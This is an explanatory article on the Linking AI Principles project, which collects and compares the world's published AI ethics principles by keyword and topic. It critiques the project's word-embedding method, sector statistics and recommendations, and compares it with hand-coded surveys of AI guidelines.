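# Linking AI Principles: comparing the world's AI principles before drafting new ones

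## What is Linking AI Principles, and why was it built?

Linking AI Principles (LAIP) is an online collection of AI principles, with tools for searching and comparing them. AI principles are short, itemised statements of the values that should guide how people build, use and govern artificial intelligence. Yi Zeng, Enmeng Lu and Cunqing Huangfu, researchers at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, introduced the collection in December 2018, when companies, governments and professional societies were publishing such statements in quick succession. In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) argued for linking the existing sets, working out what they share and where each is unusual, and combining them, rather than endorsing one set or writing another.

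### How principles multiplied

One of the earliest and most influential sets is the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, developed the 23 items around a conference of AI researchers. Item 7, "Failure Transparency", reads in full: "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why." This gives a value and a rough test for it, but doesn't specify who has to find the cause, how quickly, or what happens if nobody can.

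Statements this general have no legal force of their own. *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) argues that they are still useful because they condense a complicated subject into a few elements that people from different fields can understand and agree on, and because they can form a basis for professional codes, technical standards and regulation.

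Very few sets of AI principles existed before the autumn of 2016. At ETH Zurich, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compiled a dated list of ethics guidelines that opens with a British research council's principles of robotics, from April 2011, and has only three more entries before September 2016. That month the Partnership on AI, an alliance founded by Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft, published its "tenets". The Asilomar principles followed in January 2017, at about the same time as seven principles on algorithmic transparency from the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence issued guidelines in February, a first version of the Montreal Declaration appeared in November, and the engineers' association IEEE published its general principles in December. Google, OpenAI and a committee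 of the UK House of Lords added theirs between April and June 2018. Jobin and colleagues had collected 84 documents by the first half of 2019, and 88% of them dated from after 2016. Most of LAIP's first batch also dates from after 2016. By the dates in the 2018 paper, 2 of its 27 entries come from 2016, 13 from 2017 and 12 from 2018.

A newcomer who endorsed an existing set of principles also accepted its omissions, while one who wrote a new set added to a collection few people had read through, and quite possibly repeated most of it. With dozens of sets available, an organisation could also choose the least demanding one, or write one that was less demanding still. Jobin and colleagues observed that the issuers had a strong interest in shaping AI ethics to suit their own priorities, and that critics suspected private companies of using soft guidelines to avoid regulation.

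### The authors and their argument

According to the 2018 paper, a research centre under China's Ministry of Science and Technology funded LAIP through a project on the social ethics of AI. The paper was presented at a workshop on AI safety in Honolulu on 27 January 2019. The workshop ran alongside the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main meetings (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2019, *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019*). The programme on the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research centre, lists the LAIP paper as one of nine short poster papers. It is a few pages long, and its results are best read as first observations from a new tool.

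Zeng also led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles and of a set on AI for children, and was one of the main drafters of China's national governance principles for AI, according to Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. An undated Responsible AI UK profile, *Professor Yi Zeng*, lists advisory seats on the United Nations High-Level Advisory Body on AI, on expert groups at UNESCO and the World Health Organization, and on two Chinese national committees.

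The argument for linking starts from a claim about completeness. Each proposal (the project's word for one published document of AI principles) reflects the concerns of the people who wrote it, and in the authors' view none of them covers everything in the rest. Whoever adopts a single proposal therefore gives up whatever only the others contain. Zeng and colleagues give examples of what a drafter could lose this way:

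- The Montreal Declaration asks AI to promote the well-being of "all sentient creatures", meaning any being able to feel.
- The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence applies its guidelines to AI systems themselves, which must follow them in order to become members or "quasi-members" of society.
- IEEE holds that, for the foreseeable future, AI systems should not have rights equal to human rights and should always remain subordinate to human judgment.
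- IBM, in a 2017 statement, doubts that its "cognitive systems" will ever realistically attain consciousness or independent agency.

The examples support the claim that adopting one set has a drawback, but they also show why combining sets, the second half of the proposal, is difficult. Montreal's concern for animals could be added to almost any other set without conflict. The Japanese and IEEE positions are harder to combine, because the Japanese position envisions AI systems earning a place in society, while the IEEE position keeps them under human control, at least for now. A table can show both, but whoever writes a single framework that includes them has to decide which one to qualify. Zeng and colleagues call for a "comprehensive framework" in which the various principles interact and complete each other, but they built only the linking half of the proposal. The 2018 paper contains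 neither the framework nor a rule for settling conflicts.

Linking AI Principles notes that a proposal may omit a subject because it has a different emphasis, and that the omission doesn't necessarily mean its drafters failed to consider the subject. This seems right. The Association for Computing Machinery set out to write about transparency and accountability in algorithms, so it would be odd to fault the result for having no view on superintelligence. But if drafters leave subjects out on purpose, the incompleteness of their proposals is a stronger reason to read several before writing a new one than to think that every organisation needs everything they cover.

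According to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's project web page, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, no set of principles can be "perfect and complete for every scenario". A hospital and a car maker, for example, face different problems, and no list can anticipate all of them. In the lecture slides *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, Zeng (2020) reported that no proposal covered more than 70% of the "finer topics" under study, and concluded that proposals should complete one another instead of competing. The percentage depends on who chooses the finer topics. The slides connect the idea to the Confucian ideal of harmony with the motto "Be in Harmony, yet be different!", which also fits LAIP's approach to documents.

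Other researchers responded to the same glut of principles by condensing it. Whittlestone and colleagues describe one attempt that reduces many of the existing sets to five principles. Four come from medical ethics (autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice), and the fifth, "explicability", covers the special difficulty of understanding AI systems and holding someone accountable for them. Five headings are easier to remember and teach than 27 documents, but unusual items tend to get absorbed into the nearest heading, so Montreal's reference to sentient creatures becomes one more case of beneficence. LAIP keeps the proposals separate and records the connections between them, which preserves the unusual items but leaves the reader with more work.

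### What the collection holds

The 2018 version of Linking AI Principles included guidelines, codes and initiatives on the general governance of AI, as long as each document set out its principles explicitly, typically item by item. It excluded detailed technical discussions, including technical standards, and traditional principles of robotics. From each document it took only the text that stated the principles, in most cases the headings, plus as much of the commentary as a reader needed to understand them.

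These rules partly explain why LAIP began with 27 proposals when Jobin and colleagues found 84 documents only months later. Their list includes the British robotics principles and long policy reports from which readers have to extract the recommendations. LAIP is narrower, and its entries are more alike in form, which makes them easier for software to compare.

The authors sorted the 27 by the kind of body that issued them:

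| Source | Proposals | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Academia, non-profits and non-governmental organisations | 13 | Asilomar AI Principles; Montreal Declaration; the Partnership on AI's tenets |
| Governments | 4 | the House of Lords' AI Code; the Japanese communications ministry's AI R&D Principles |
| Industry | 10 | Google's AI principles; the OpenAI Charter; Sony's AI ethics guidelines |

The groups are loosely drawn. The first group includes the Partnership on AI, which five technology companies founded, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. OpenAI is classed as industry, although it called itself a non-profit at the time, according to a footnote in the paper. Two of the four government entries come from a single Japanese ministry and the other two are British and European, so the United States and Chinese governments are absent. Microsoft and IBM each count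 twice. Microsoft's two entries are its company principles and ten rules that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, published in *Slate*. Any average for "governments" or "industry" in the 2018 data is therefore based on a small and somewhat accidental sample.

Only one of the 27 proposals, the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, comes from China, and its web address is on the server of the authors' own institute. The authors thus have a connection to one of the proposals they compare, which the paper does not discuss. A June 2019 article by TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, offers a plausible explanation for the absence of other Chinese entries. Neither Baidu nor Tencent had formally published its principles by then, and most of what their representatives had said on the subject was in Chinese and for a domestic audience.

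The collection then grew quickly for two years and more slowly afterwards. Zeng counted at least 76 proposals worldwide by the end of October 2020, citing the LAIP site. The collection held 90 documents when *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), a Brazilian-led review of 200 guidelines, drew on it. *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (Younas, 2025) describes a curated database of over 100 frameworks and names Baidu and Tencent among the issuers, so the Chinese companies missing in 2018 had been added by then. Younas is Zeng's doctoral student and presumably knows the project well, but "over 100" is a round figure.

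LAIP's collection is also small compared with the number of documents in existence. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) quotes a 2024 report by the UN advisory body on which Zeng sat, which refers to "hundreds of guides, frameworks, and principles". Many of those would not meet LAIP's entry rules, so it is hard to tell how many eligible documents are missing. New sets that look eligible keep appearing, such as the *DCO Principles for Ethical AI* (2025) from the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, so a drafter who treats LAIP as a complete register will miss some.

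### What a visitor can do on the site

The simplest use of LAIP is as a directory. In 2019 TechNode sent its readers there for a full list of statements on AI principles, and many visitors may need only a list with the texts in one place.

The site also lets users compare proposals by keyword, topic, or paragraph. A keyword search shows which proposals use a term or a related one. Zeng and colleagues group their keywords under ten general topics, such as privacy and safety, and software marks a topic as present when it finds one of those keywords or a word close to it in meaning. A paragraph search lists principles that resemble a given one in meaning, even where the wording differs. The site stores the links between proposals in RDF and OWL, standard formats for recording how items relate in a way that other programs can read.

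For instance, someone drafting a clause on explanations could search for "transparency" and find two Asilomar principles, one on tracing the cause of a harm and one on explaining automated decisions in court. After comparing them with each other and with what other organisations wrote, the drafter might notice that these are separate requirements and that the new clause has to specify which one it imposes.

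It is unclear whether the site is still online and up to date in December 2026. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Projects* page lists LAIP first and mentions covering "existing and upcoming" proposals, but is undated. The most recent sign of use is Younas's May 2025 paper, which does not give the date of the last addition to the site.

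## How does it compare one set of principles with another?

LAIP compares whole proposals by counting words, so its results depend on which words it counts and how it converts the matches into scores.

### Choosing the keywords

To search the 27 proposals, Zeng and colleagues drew up a list of 57 keywords by hand and sorted it under ten topics:

| Topic | Number of keywords | Examples |
|---|---|---|
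| Humanity | 11 | well-being, dignity, human right, education |
| Collaboration | 4 | partnership, cooperation, dialogue |
| Share | 5 | share, equal, inequality |
| Fairness | 5 | justice, bias, discrimination |
| Transparency | 7 | explainable, audit, opaque |
| Privacy | 7 | personal information, informed, notice and consent |
| Security | 5 | cyberattack, hacks, confidential |
| Safety | 8 | verification, test, human control |
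| Accountability | 2 | accountability, responsibility |
| AGI/ASI | 3 | AGI, superintelligence, super intelligence |

AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches human ability across most tasks, and ASI (artificial superintelligence) is AI that far exceeds it. Some of the other keywords, such as "explicit confirmation" and "control the data" under privacy, are so specific that they presumably came from particular proposals.

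### Expanding the list

An exact search for "collaboration" would miss a proposal that only uses "collaborating". To catch such cases, Linking AI Principles uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. They are learned from text so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers.

The embeddings came from word2vec, a method that Mikolov, Corrado and Chen (2013) developed at Google and described in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. Many earlier language systems treated each word as a separate unit, so "fair" was no closer to "unfair" than to "tractor". Word2vec works through a large body of text and adjusts each word's numbers to better predict the words nearby, which is the aim given in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013). Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar numbers.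 LAIP used embeddings that Google had trained on news, apparently the public set described in *Sentence Similarity Measures for Fine-Grained Estimation of Topical Relevance in Learner Essays* (2016). That set has 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases, learned from 100 billion words of news.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 the highest value:

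cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products when the two lists are multiplied number by number. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. In an invented example with two numbers per word, "fairness" is (3, 4), "unfair" is (4, 3) and "tractor" is (4, −3). Each has a length of 5. The similarity of "fairness" and "unfair" is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24/25, or 0.96. For "fairness" and "tractor" it is (12 − 12) / 25, or 0.

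For each keyword, the software ranked other words by this measure. The authors then read down the ranking to the first word whose meaning was obviously different from the keyword's, and discarded that word and everything below it. They also added some phrases with similar meanings. "Fairness" gained "fair", "fairer", "unfair" and "unfairness", and "collaboration" gained its plural and five other forms, such as "collaborative" and "collaborates".

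In these two examples, the expansion mostly adds grammatical forms, which a much simpler tool could also have found. It also adds opposites, which makes sense for finding a subject, because a principle against unfair treatment is about fairness. But the count no longer shows whether a sentence uses a term or its opposite. The cut-off also depends on judgment. A good synonym that ranks just below a bad one is lost. Another reader might have stopped at a different point, and Zeng and colleagues don't mention having a second reader.

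Linking AI Principles reports that expanding its list of terms greatly increased the number of topics detected, and concludes that the analysis became more accurate. But a longer list can only add matches, whether or not they are right, so detecting more topics doesn't show greater accuracy. Testing accuracy would require comparing the matches with what a human reader finds in the same texts, which the 2018 paper doesn't do.

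### Topic coverage and the two rankings

Topic coverage is the percentage of the ten topics that a proposal mentions at least once. The guiding principles of SAP, a German software company, appeared to omit share, accountability and AGI/ASI, which gives a coverage of 70%. The Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, hosted by the authors' own institute, mentioned eight topics, or 80%.

Linking AI Principles also ranks proposals by how many of the keywords they cover, which reverses the order of SAP and the Harmonious principles. SAP came 10th by keywords but tied for 14th by topics, while the Harmonious principles came 16th by keywords but tied for 7th by topics. SAP's text deals at length with collaboration, fairness, privacy and safety, so it uses many of the words listed under those headings. The Harmonious principles touch on more subjects but go into less detail. The uneven spread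 of keywords across topics widens the gap. The three topics that SAP missed make up 30% of the topics but contain only 10 of the 57 hand-chosen keywords, or about 18%.

The topic ranking is also very sensitive to small differences in wording. The two proposals differ by one topic but are seven places apart, because many proposals have the same score. A single use of the word "responsibility" in SAP's text would have moved SAP from 14th to a tie for 7th. Small differences in rank therefore deserve little weight, and Linking AI Principles also urges caution about differences of emphasis.

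### How the site stores the links

RDF, one of the two formats in which LAIP records its links, breaks information into statements with three parts: a thing, a relation and another thing. Two such statements might be "Asilomar principle 7 – addresses – transparency" and "ACM principles – addresses – transparency". A program that reads both can connect the two documents even if nobody has linked them directly. OWL, the other format, adds definitions of the relations. For instance, it can specify that "is similar to" works in both directions, so that a link from one principle to another also counts as a link back. (The relation names here are illustrative, as Zeng and colleagues don't print their own.) Two principles linked in this way share a subject but may still contradict each other.

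### What a count of words misses

Because one mention is enough, a passing reference earns as much topic coverage as a detailed commitment. A later study of American policy, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), suggests how much this can matter. It examined 684 federal documents and separated those that merely mention a risk from those that describe measures against it in detail, typically in a paragraph or more. Security weaknesses in AI systems were mentioned or covered in detail in 332 documents and lack of transparency in 163, so security looks twice as prominent. But only 73 documents treated security in detail, compared with 72 for transparency. The same threshold would be too strict for AI principles, many of which are a sentence long, though a drafter could still ask whether a principle names anything that someone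 has to do.

Keyword counts also don't reflect negation or strength of commitment. IEEE's statement against giving AI systems "rights and privileges equal to human rights" contains "equal", a keyword for share, and "human right", a keyword for humanity. Under LAIP's rules, it would count towards both topics even though it rejects that equality. "We must protect privacy" and "we hope to consider privacy" would count the same, since each contains the keyword once.

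The results also depend on the choice of topics. "Equal" belongs to share and "discrimination" to fairness, but another researcher might reasonably treat them as one topic. SAP's coverage would then be 7 of 9, or 78%, without any change to its text. There is no topic for the environment or for jobs, so a passage on job losses from UNI Global Union, a federation of trade unions, would count only if it used a keyword from another topic. No list of topics avoids this problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for comparing AI policies that also uses keywords and cosine similarity. It argues that every such framework involves value choices about what to measure, and that its makers should make those choices visible and open to challenge. LAIP does fairly well by that standard, since the 2018 paper prints all the hand-chosen keywords,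 although it gives only examples of the expanded lists.

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that words with several meanings are another problem. In the Asilomar principles, "race" refers to an arms race, which belongs under collaboration, while in UNI Global Union's it appears beside gender and sexual orientation, which belongs under fairness. In the Asilomar principles, "self-improvement" refers to something AI systems might do that calls for caution, while the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence asks it of researchers. Neither word is among the 57 keywords, so these examples illustrate the risk but don't prove that the published scores are wrong.

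The ambiguity of the keyword "transparency" is hard to remove because its senses are related. Asilomar has separate principles for transparency that serves fairness and transparency that serves safety. Linking AI Principles finds that other proposals usually adopt one meaning or mix the two, and the keyword count treats all these uses alike.

### Hand coding

A person who reads the documents and assigns passages to themes can tell whether "race" refers to an arms race or to ethnicity, and will notice the word "not". The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic compared 32 principles documents side by side in this way, with up to 80 data points for each. But the work is slow, and readers disagree. In *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, several people independently judged whether passages acknowledged a risk. Their agreement ranged from 0.43 to 0.72 on Cohen's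 kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model agreed with the human coders somewhat better than they agreed with each other, at 0.64 to 0.88. If people differ this much over a yes-or-no question, they will probably differ more over which of ten topics a principle belongs to. Hand coding therefore avoids the main faults of a keyword count but adds some inconsistency, which researchers can measure.

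### Comparing whole sentences

Newer models can produce an embedding for a whole sentence. Word2vec gives "race" the same numbers wherever it appears, but these models take the surrounding words into account, which mostly prevents confusion between unrelated senses of a word. They also make the keyword list unnecessary.

Albayrakoglu and Aydin (2026), in *Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics and the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act*, applied this approach to the Act and encyclopedia entries on three ethical theories: virtue ethics, which centres on character; deontological ethics, which centres on duties; and consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. They used eight models to turn every sentence of the entries and the Act into an embedding. They then averaged the embeddings for each text and calculated the cosine similarity between the averages, treating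 the Act's preamble and its legal provisions separately.

All eight models placed deontological ethics closest to both parts of the Act. One model gave it a similarity of 0.44 with the preamble, against 0.36 for consequentialism and 0.35 for virtue ethics. Another put all three between 0.92 and 0.94, so a score means little without the others from the same model. The study therefore combined the models' rankings instead of averaging their scores.

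The agreement between models is impressive, but Albayrakoglu and Aydin ask whether the result reflects a shared philosophy or only the fact that duty-based ethics and legislation are both written as rules. They recommend comparing the Act with other laws to find out. If a tax code came out just as close to duty-based ethics, the result would be weak evidence about the moral basis of AI regulation.

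Their own figures give another reason for caution. In every model, the three theories were more similar to one another than any of them was to the Act, and deontological ethics and consequentialism were the closest pair. These two theories disagree about what makes an act right, but their entries resemble each other because they discuss the same subject in the same academic style. Two sets of AI principles could look alike for the same reason. Style can also change over time without a change in substance. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found that papers on AI safety were growing more similar to papers on AI ethics, and warned that AI writing tools may be partly responsible.

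Sentence embeddings don't solve the problem of negation either. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested ten models, including two of the eight that Albayrakoglu and Aydin used. One of those two gave the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a similarity of 0.94 to a paraphrase and 0.97 to its own negation. Across sentence pairs that people had judged almost identical in meaning, the models placed a sentence closer to its negation than to its paraphrase in nearly a quarter of cases. A search for principles resembling "AI systems should have legal rights" could therefore return "AI systems should not have legal rights" near the top of the results.

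### Language models as coders

Large language models can follow written coding instructions, so they can record more than a document's subject. The ratings that Hung and colleagues used came from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, whose researchers had a model score about 1,000 documents for how fully each one covered 24 risks. Scoring this way removes the rule that one mention is enough. However, the check on the model was small. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a trial that compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. The MIT researchers also found that the model tended to credit a document with covering a risk when the text merely contained governance-related language, a subtler version of LAIP's problem with keywords.

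Negation and strength of commitment remain difficult for language models. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37–71% of cases, such as answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) tested whether models could tell if a sentence expressed a duty. On one set of sentences, most models found a duty in fewer than half when the wording contained no term such as "must", and in over 90% when it did. A model that codes AI principles may therefore mistake forceful wording for a firm commitment.

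For now, it is sensible to let a model find and sort the passages and have people check its decisions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) used this approach. Expert reviewers overruled the model where they disagreed with it, two researchers had to validate any entry marked low-confidence, and the dataset keeps the original wording of each provision beside its code so that others can check the decision.

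## What did the comparison find, and do the findings hold?

Only one of the 27 proposals in the 2018 comparison mentioned all ten topics, and most left out AGI and ASI. Eight of the top ten proposals by keywords were also in the top ten by topics, so the two rankings largely agreed.

The one full score seems to conflict with the project's starting claim that no proposal is complete. Zeng and colleagues can keep the claim if a proposal can mention every topic in the comparison and still leave out something worth covering, which seems reasonable.

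The comparison also found differences between the three groups of issuers. Companies wrote more about collaboration and less about privacy and security. Governments wrote more about security, and significantly less about accountability than the group of academic bodies and non-profits.

The unusual provisions were Montreal's on sentient creatures, the Japanese society's on AI as a "quasi-member" of society, IEEE's on subordination to humans and IBM's on consciousness. They came from reading the proposals, because a count of preset keywords misses any idea that isn't on the list. Jobin and colleagues later attributed the phrase "all sentient creatures" only to Montreal among their 84 documents, so that provision does seem to have been rare.

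### Are the differences between sectors real?

The government group contained only four documents, so each counted for a quarter of the average, and two of them came from the same Japanese ministry. If one document used a word eight times and the other three never used it, the average would be two, the same as if all four had used it twice.

Zeng and colleagues marked a difference as significant when a t-test gave a p-value below 0.05. A t-test compares the gap between two averages with the variation inside each group. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the groups didn't really differ. At this threshold, 1 test in 20 gives a false alarm when there is nothing to find. Three groups form three pairs, and comparing every pair on all ten topics takes 30 tests:

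30 × 0.05 = 1.5

With 30 tests at a threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce one or two "significant" differences on average. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. They aren't quite independent, because each group appears in two of the three pairs. The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which would lower it to about 0.0017 here. The 2018 paper doesn't mention any correction. The accountability result could still be real, but a larger sample was needed to confirm it.

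A low count may also mean little. Jobin and colleagues list one of the four government documents, the Japanese ministry's draft research guidelines, among the texts that hold AI developers responsible for what AI does. Even if governments used the words "accountability" and "responsibility" less often than academics did, at least one of them addressed the subject.

The sector results also depend on which bodies count as industry. Jobin and colleagues class the Partnership on AI and the Information Technology Industry Council as private-sector alliances and OpenAI as a non-profit, while LAIP does the reverse. Such choices can change a result considerably. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) compared 22 guidelines and found that those from industry covered 9.1 issues on average, against 10.8 for those from science. Its industry group includes two documents from IEEE, which LAIP treats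 as a non-profit. Moving them to the science group would lower the industry average to 6.8 and raise the science average to 11.7, widening the gap from 1.7 issues to 4.9.

Zeng and colleagues suggest motives for some of the differences. Companies might bring up collaboration because they benefit from it but may have a less collaborative atmosphere than academia. They might prefer not to mention privacy and security because these are sensitive matters for them. Word counts can't test these guesses. Sensitivity could just as easily lead a company to write more about privacy to reassure its customers, and SAP's principles do discuss privacy at length.

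The choice of keywords may explain the collaboration result. One of the topic's four keywords is "partnership", and Nadella's ten rules for Microsoft come from an article called "The Partnership of the Future", about humans and AI working together. A company that writes about this kind of partnership scores for collaboration even if it doesn't promise to cooperate with anyone.

### Do the recommendations follow from the data?

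The 2018 paper ends with three recommendations for future research and for people drafting AI principles.

Zeng and colleagues recommend that academia and industry pay more attention to safety, arguing that governments have recognised its importance while many AI companies "have not taken this seriously". But the sector differences they describe concern security, which LAIP treats as a separate topic. A table in Hagendorff's 2019 preprint, which combines safety and cybersecurity, shows that Microsoft and Google cover the subject and DeepMind and IBM omit it. Four companies are too few to settle the matter, and an even split is weak evidence that the industry ignores safety. The recommendation also goes against Zeng and colleagues' own warning that a missing topic may reflect a different emphasis. It may well be good advice, but the comparison doesn't establish that.

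**Long-term planning for AGI and ASI** has the best support, since the count found that most proposals left the subject out. The finding is probably a little overstated, because the hand-chosen list has only three keywords for the topic and omits the full phrase "artificial general intelligence". IEEE's position on the rights of AI systems and IBM's on machine consciousness both bear on the long term, but neither statement contains any of the three keywords.

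Hagendorff considered the omission justifiable because AGI was "purely speculative", but suggested that guidelines could perhaps discuss banning some lines of research. That argument dates from early 2020 and has weakened as AI has become more capable. Hagendorff also overstated the omission by reporting that none of the 22 guidelines discussed AGI. The sample includes the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* of May 2019, which call for continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. Zeng led the drafting of those principles, so the recommendation had reached at least one new proposal within five months.

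AGI seems to have spread slowly as a topic after that. In 2025, two academic summaries of the common ground still gave it no heading of its own. Younas lists ten shared themes, and the closest is "long-term responsibility". *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a comparison of regulatory approaches, lists eight, from privacy to the promotion of human values. It credits them to LAIP, but they match the eight themes of a 2020 Harvard survey rather than LAIP's ten topics, so the list may describe an earlier period. The two summaries suggest that AGI had not become a standard theme by 2025, but neither counts documents, so they don't show what share of newer proposals address it.

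Zeng and colleagues observe that existing proposals concentrate on benefits to humans and neglect how society is changing. They recommend "harmonious" rather than human-centred design, which would consider both humans and future AI as "cognitive living systems". The count can't support this recommendation, because LAIP has a topic for humanity, with "human-centered" among its keywords, but none for the interests of AI systems or for coexistence with them. Even if every proposal put humans first, that wouldn't show that the drafters' values were mistaken.

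The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Ethical Principles, Norms and Specifications* credits Zeng with the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, which the authors' institute hosted. The 2018 paper cites them as the "HAIP Initiative". Its lead author therefore wrote one of the texts it compared, helped choose the topics on which that text scored 80%, and recommended the approach in that text's title. One document among 27 can't have changed the overall results much, but the paper should have disclosed the connection.

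Zeng's later work only partly adopts the recommendation. The Beijing principles have a clause on "Harmony and Cooperation", but it is about cooperation between disciplines, sectors and regions. Another clause requires AI research to serve humanity and conform to human values. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023) go further. They describe a society with a "human-based" core and ethics that would extend to relations with other forms of living intelligence. Official Chinese policy has remained human-centred. According to China Daily, a May 2026 guideline states that "the leadership over AI applications belongs to humans".

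### What the hand-coded surveys found

Three larger or more detailed surveys, all hand-coded, appeared within about a year of the LAIP paper. They were Jobin's, Hagendorff's, and *Principled Artificial Intelligence* by Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020), the final version of the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic's comparison. It covered 36 documents, up from 32 in the earlier version.

| Survey | Sample | Method | Leading themes |
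|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 27 proposals | Software searched for keywords under ten preset topics; one mention was enough | No single leader reported; AGI/ASI mostly absent |
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 documents | Two researchers coded passages and grouped them into 11 principles | Transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence (60), responsibility (60), privacy (47) |
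| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 documents | Readers sorted the principles into eight themes | Fairness (all 36), privacy and accountability (97% each) |
| Hagendorff | 22 guidelines | One researcher marked issues that a text discussed in at least a paragraph, with an exception for very short texts | Privacy (18), fairness (18), accountability (17) |

The surveys use different thresholds for counting a theme, but they agree on a core of fairness, transparency, privacy, accountability and safety, all of which are also LAIP topics. The general finding from 2018 that many documents name the same few themes therefore holds up much better than the differences between sectors.

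The exact percentages depend on which documents are sampled and how principles are grouped. Privacy appears in 97% of Fjeld's documents, 82% of Hagendorff's and 56% of Jobin's. Hagendorff chose guidelines that tried to cover the whole field, while Jobin and colleagues also surveyed reports on narrower subjects, such as gender inclusion. Transparency ranks first in Jobin's survey partly because that heading includes explainability, which Hagendorff counted separately.

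The surveys also share many of their documents. At least eight sets of AI principles, including those of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute, appear in LAIP's sample, Jobin's and Hagendorff's. Jobin's list contains at least 20 of LAIP's 27. Because of this overlap, matching results from the three surveys are weaker confirmation than they would be if each survey had used different documents.

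Researchers who coded documents by hand also found gaps that LAIP could not detect. Jobin and colleagues found sustainability in 14 of their 84 documents and solidarity in 6, and argued that both deserved more attention. Hagendorff found only two guidelines that discussed the hidden burdens of AI, such as energy use and the labour of people who label data. A proposal could score 100% on LAIP's topics without mentioning any of these.

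### Do shared words amount to agreement?

Jessica Fjeld, the Harvard survey's lead author, began collecting AI principles in early 2018 and noticed "some recurring vocabulary" in each new document. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), she recalled wondering how similar the documents really were, which researchers still disagree about.

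Younas gives the most optimistic interpretation, that LAIP's collection reveals "deep ethical convergence despite cultural diversity". Different traditions may arrive at fairness through individual rights in Western ethics, social harmony in Confucian thought or divine justice in Islamic law, but they recognise it as a question worth addressing together. Younas calls this process "cultural co-genesis", meaning that cultures produce ethical values through contact with one another rather than simply bringing values they have already formed.

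The evidence for this is thin. Younas, a doctoral student of Zeng's, describes the method as an "interpretive reading" of LAIP's keyword list and gives no counts. But Zeng's group chose those keywords to search the proposals, so the presence of "fairness" on the list shows only that the group looked for it, not how many documents from each culture contain it. At least two of Younas's ten shared themes were uncommon in the documents that Jobin and colleagues counted, with sustainability appearing in 17% and dignity in 15%. Later documents may have raised those figures, but Younas doesn't provide new ones.

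Geography is also a problem, because agreement among Jobin's 84 documents is largely agreement among rich countries. The United States and the United Kingdom produced more than a third of the documents, and no African or South American country had one of its own.

Younas also observes that many frameworks now cite or echo one another, and takes this as a sign of dialogue. It could equally be copying, in which case a hundred similar documents would reflect far fewer than a hundred independent judgments. Hagendorff explains the overlap differently, arguing that the most common themes, such as privacy, fairness and accountability, tend to be ones engineers already have technical fixes for. Drafters in Beijing and California could converge on such a list because they have similar training.

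Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, doubts that the documents agree in any useful sense. Philosophers call words like "fairness" and "dignity" essentially contested concepts, because people can reasonably disagree about what they mean, depending on their political and philosophical beliefs. The disagreement shows only when somebody has to apply the words. People can all sign a vague statement without resolving it. Mittelstadt warns, "We must not confuse high-level compromise with *a priori* consensus".

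Jobin and colleagues' reading supports this. Documents calling for transparency differed widely on what to disclose, such as source code, a system's limitations or the investments behind it. Data protection offices and non-profits mostly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Two themes can also conflict. Reducing bias may require larger and more diverse datasets, but protecting privacy may mean letting people withhold their data.

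Two sources in LAIP's sample directly conflict. Jobin and colleagues cite Sage, a British software company, for the view that AI should be accountable in a human-like manner, and UNI Global Union among the sources holding that only humans can be ultimately responsible. Both positions fall under accountability, so a count by topic would record them as agreement.

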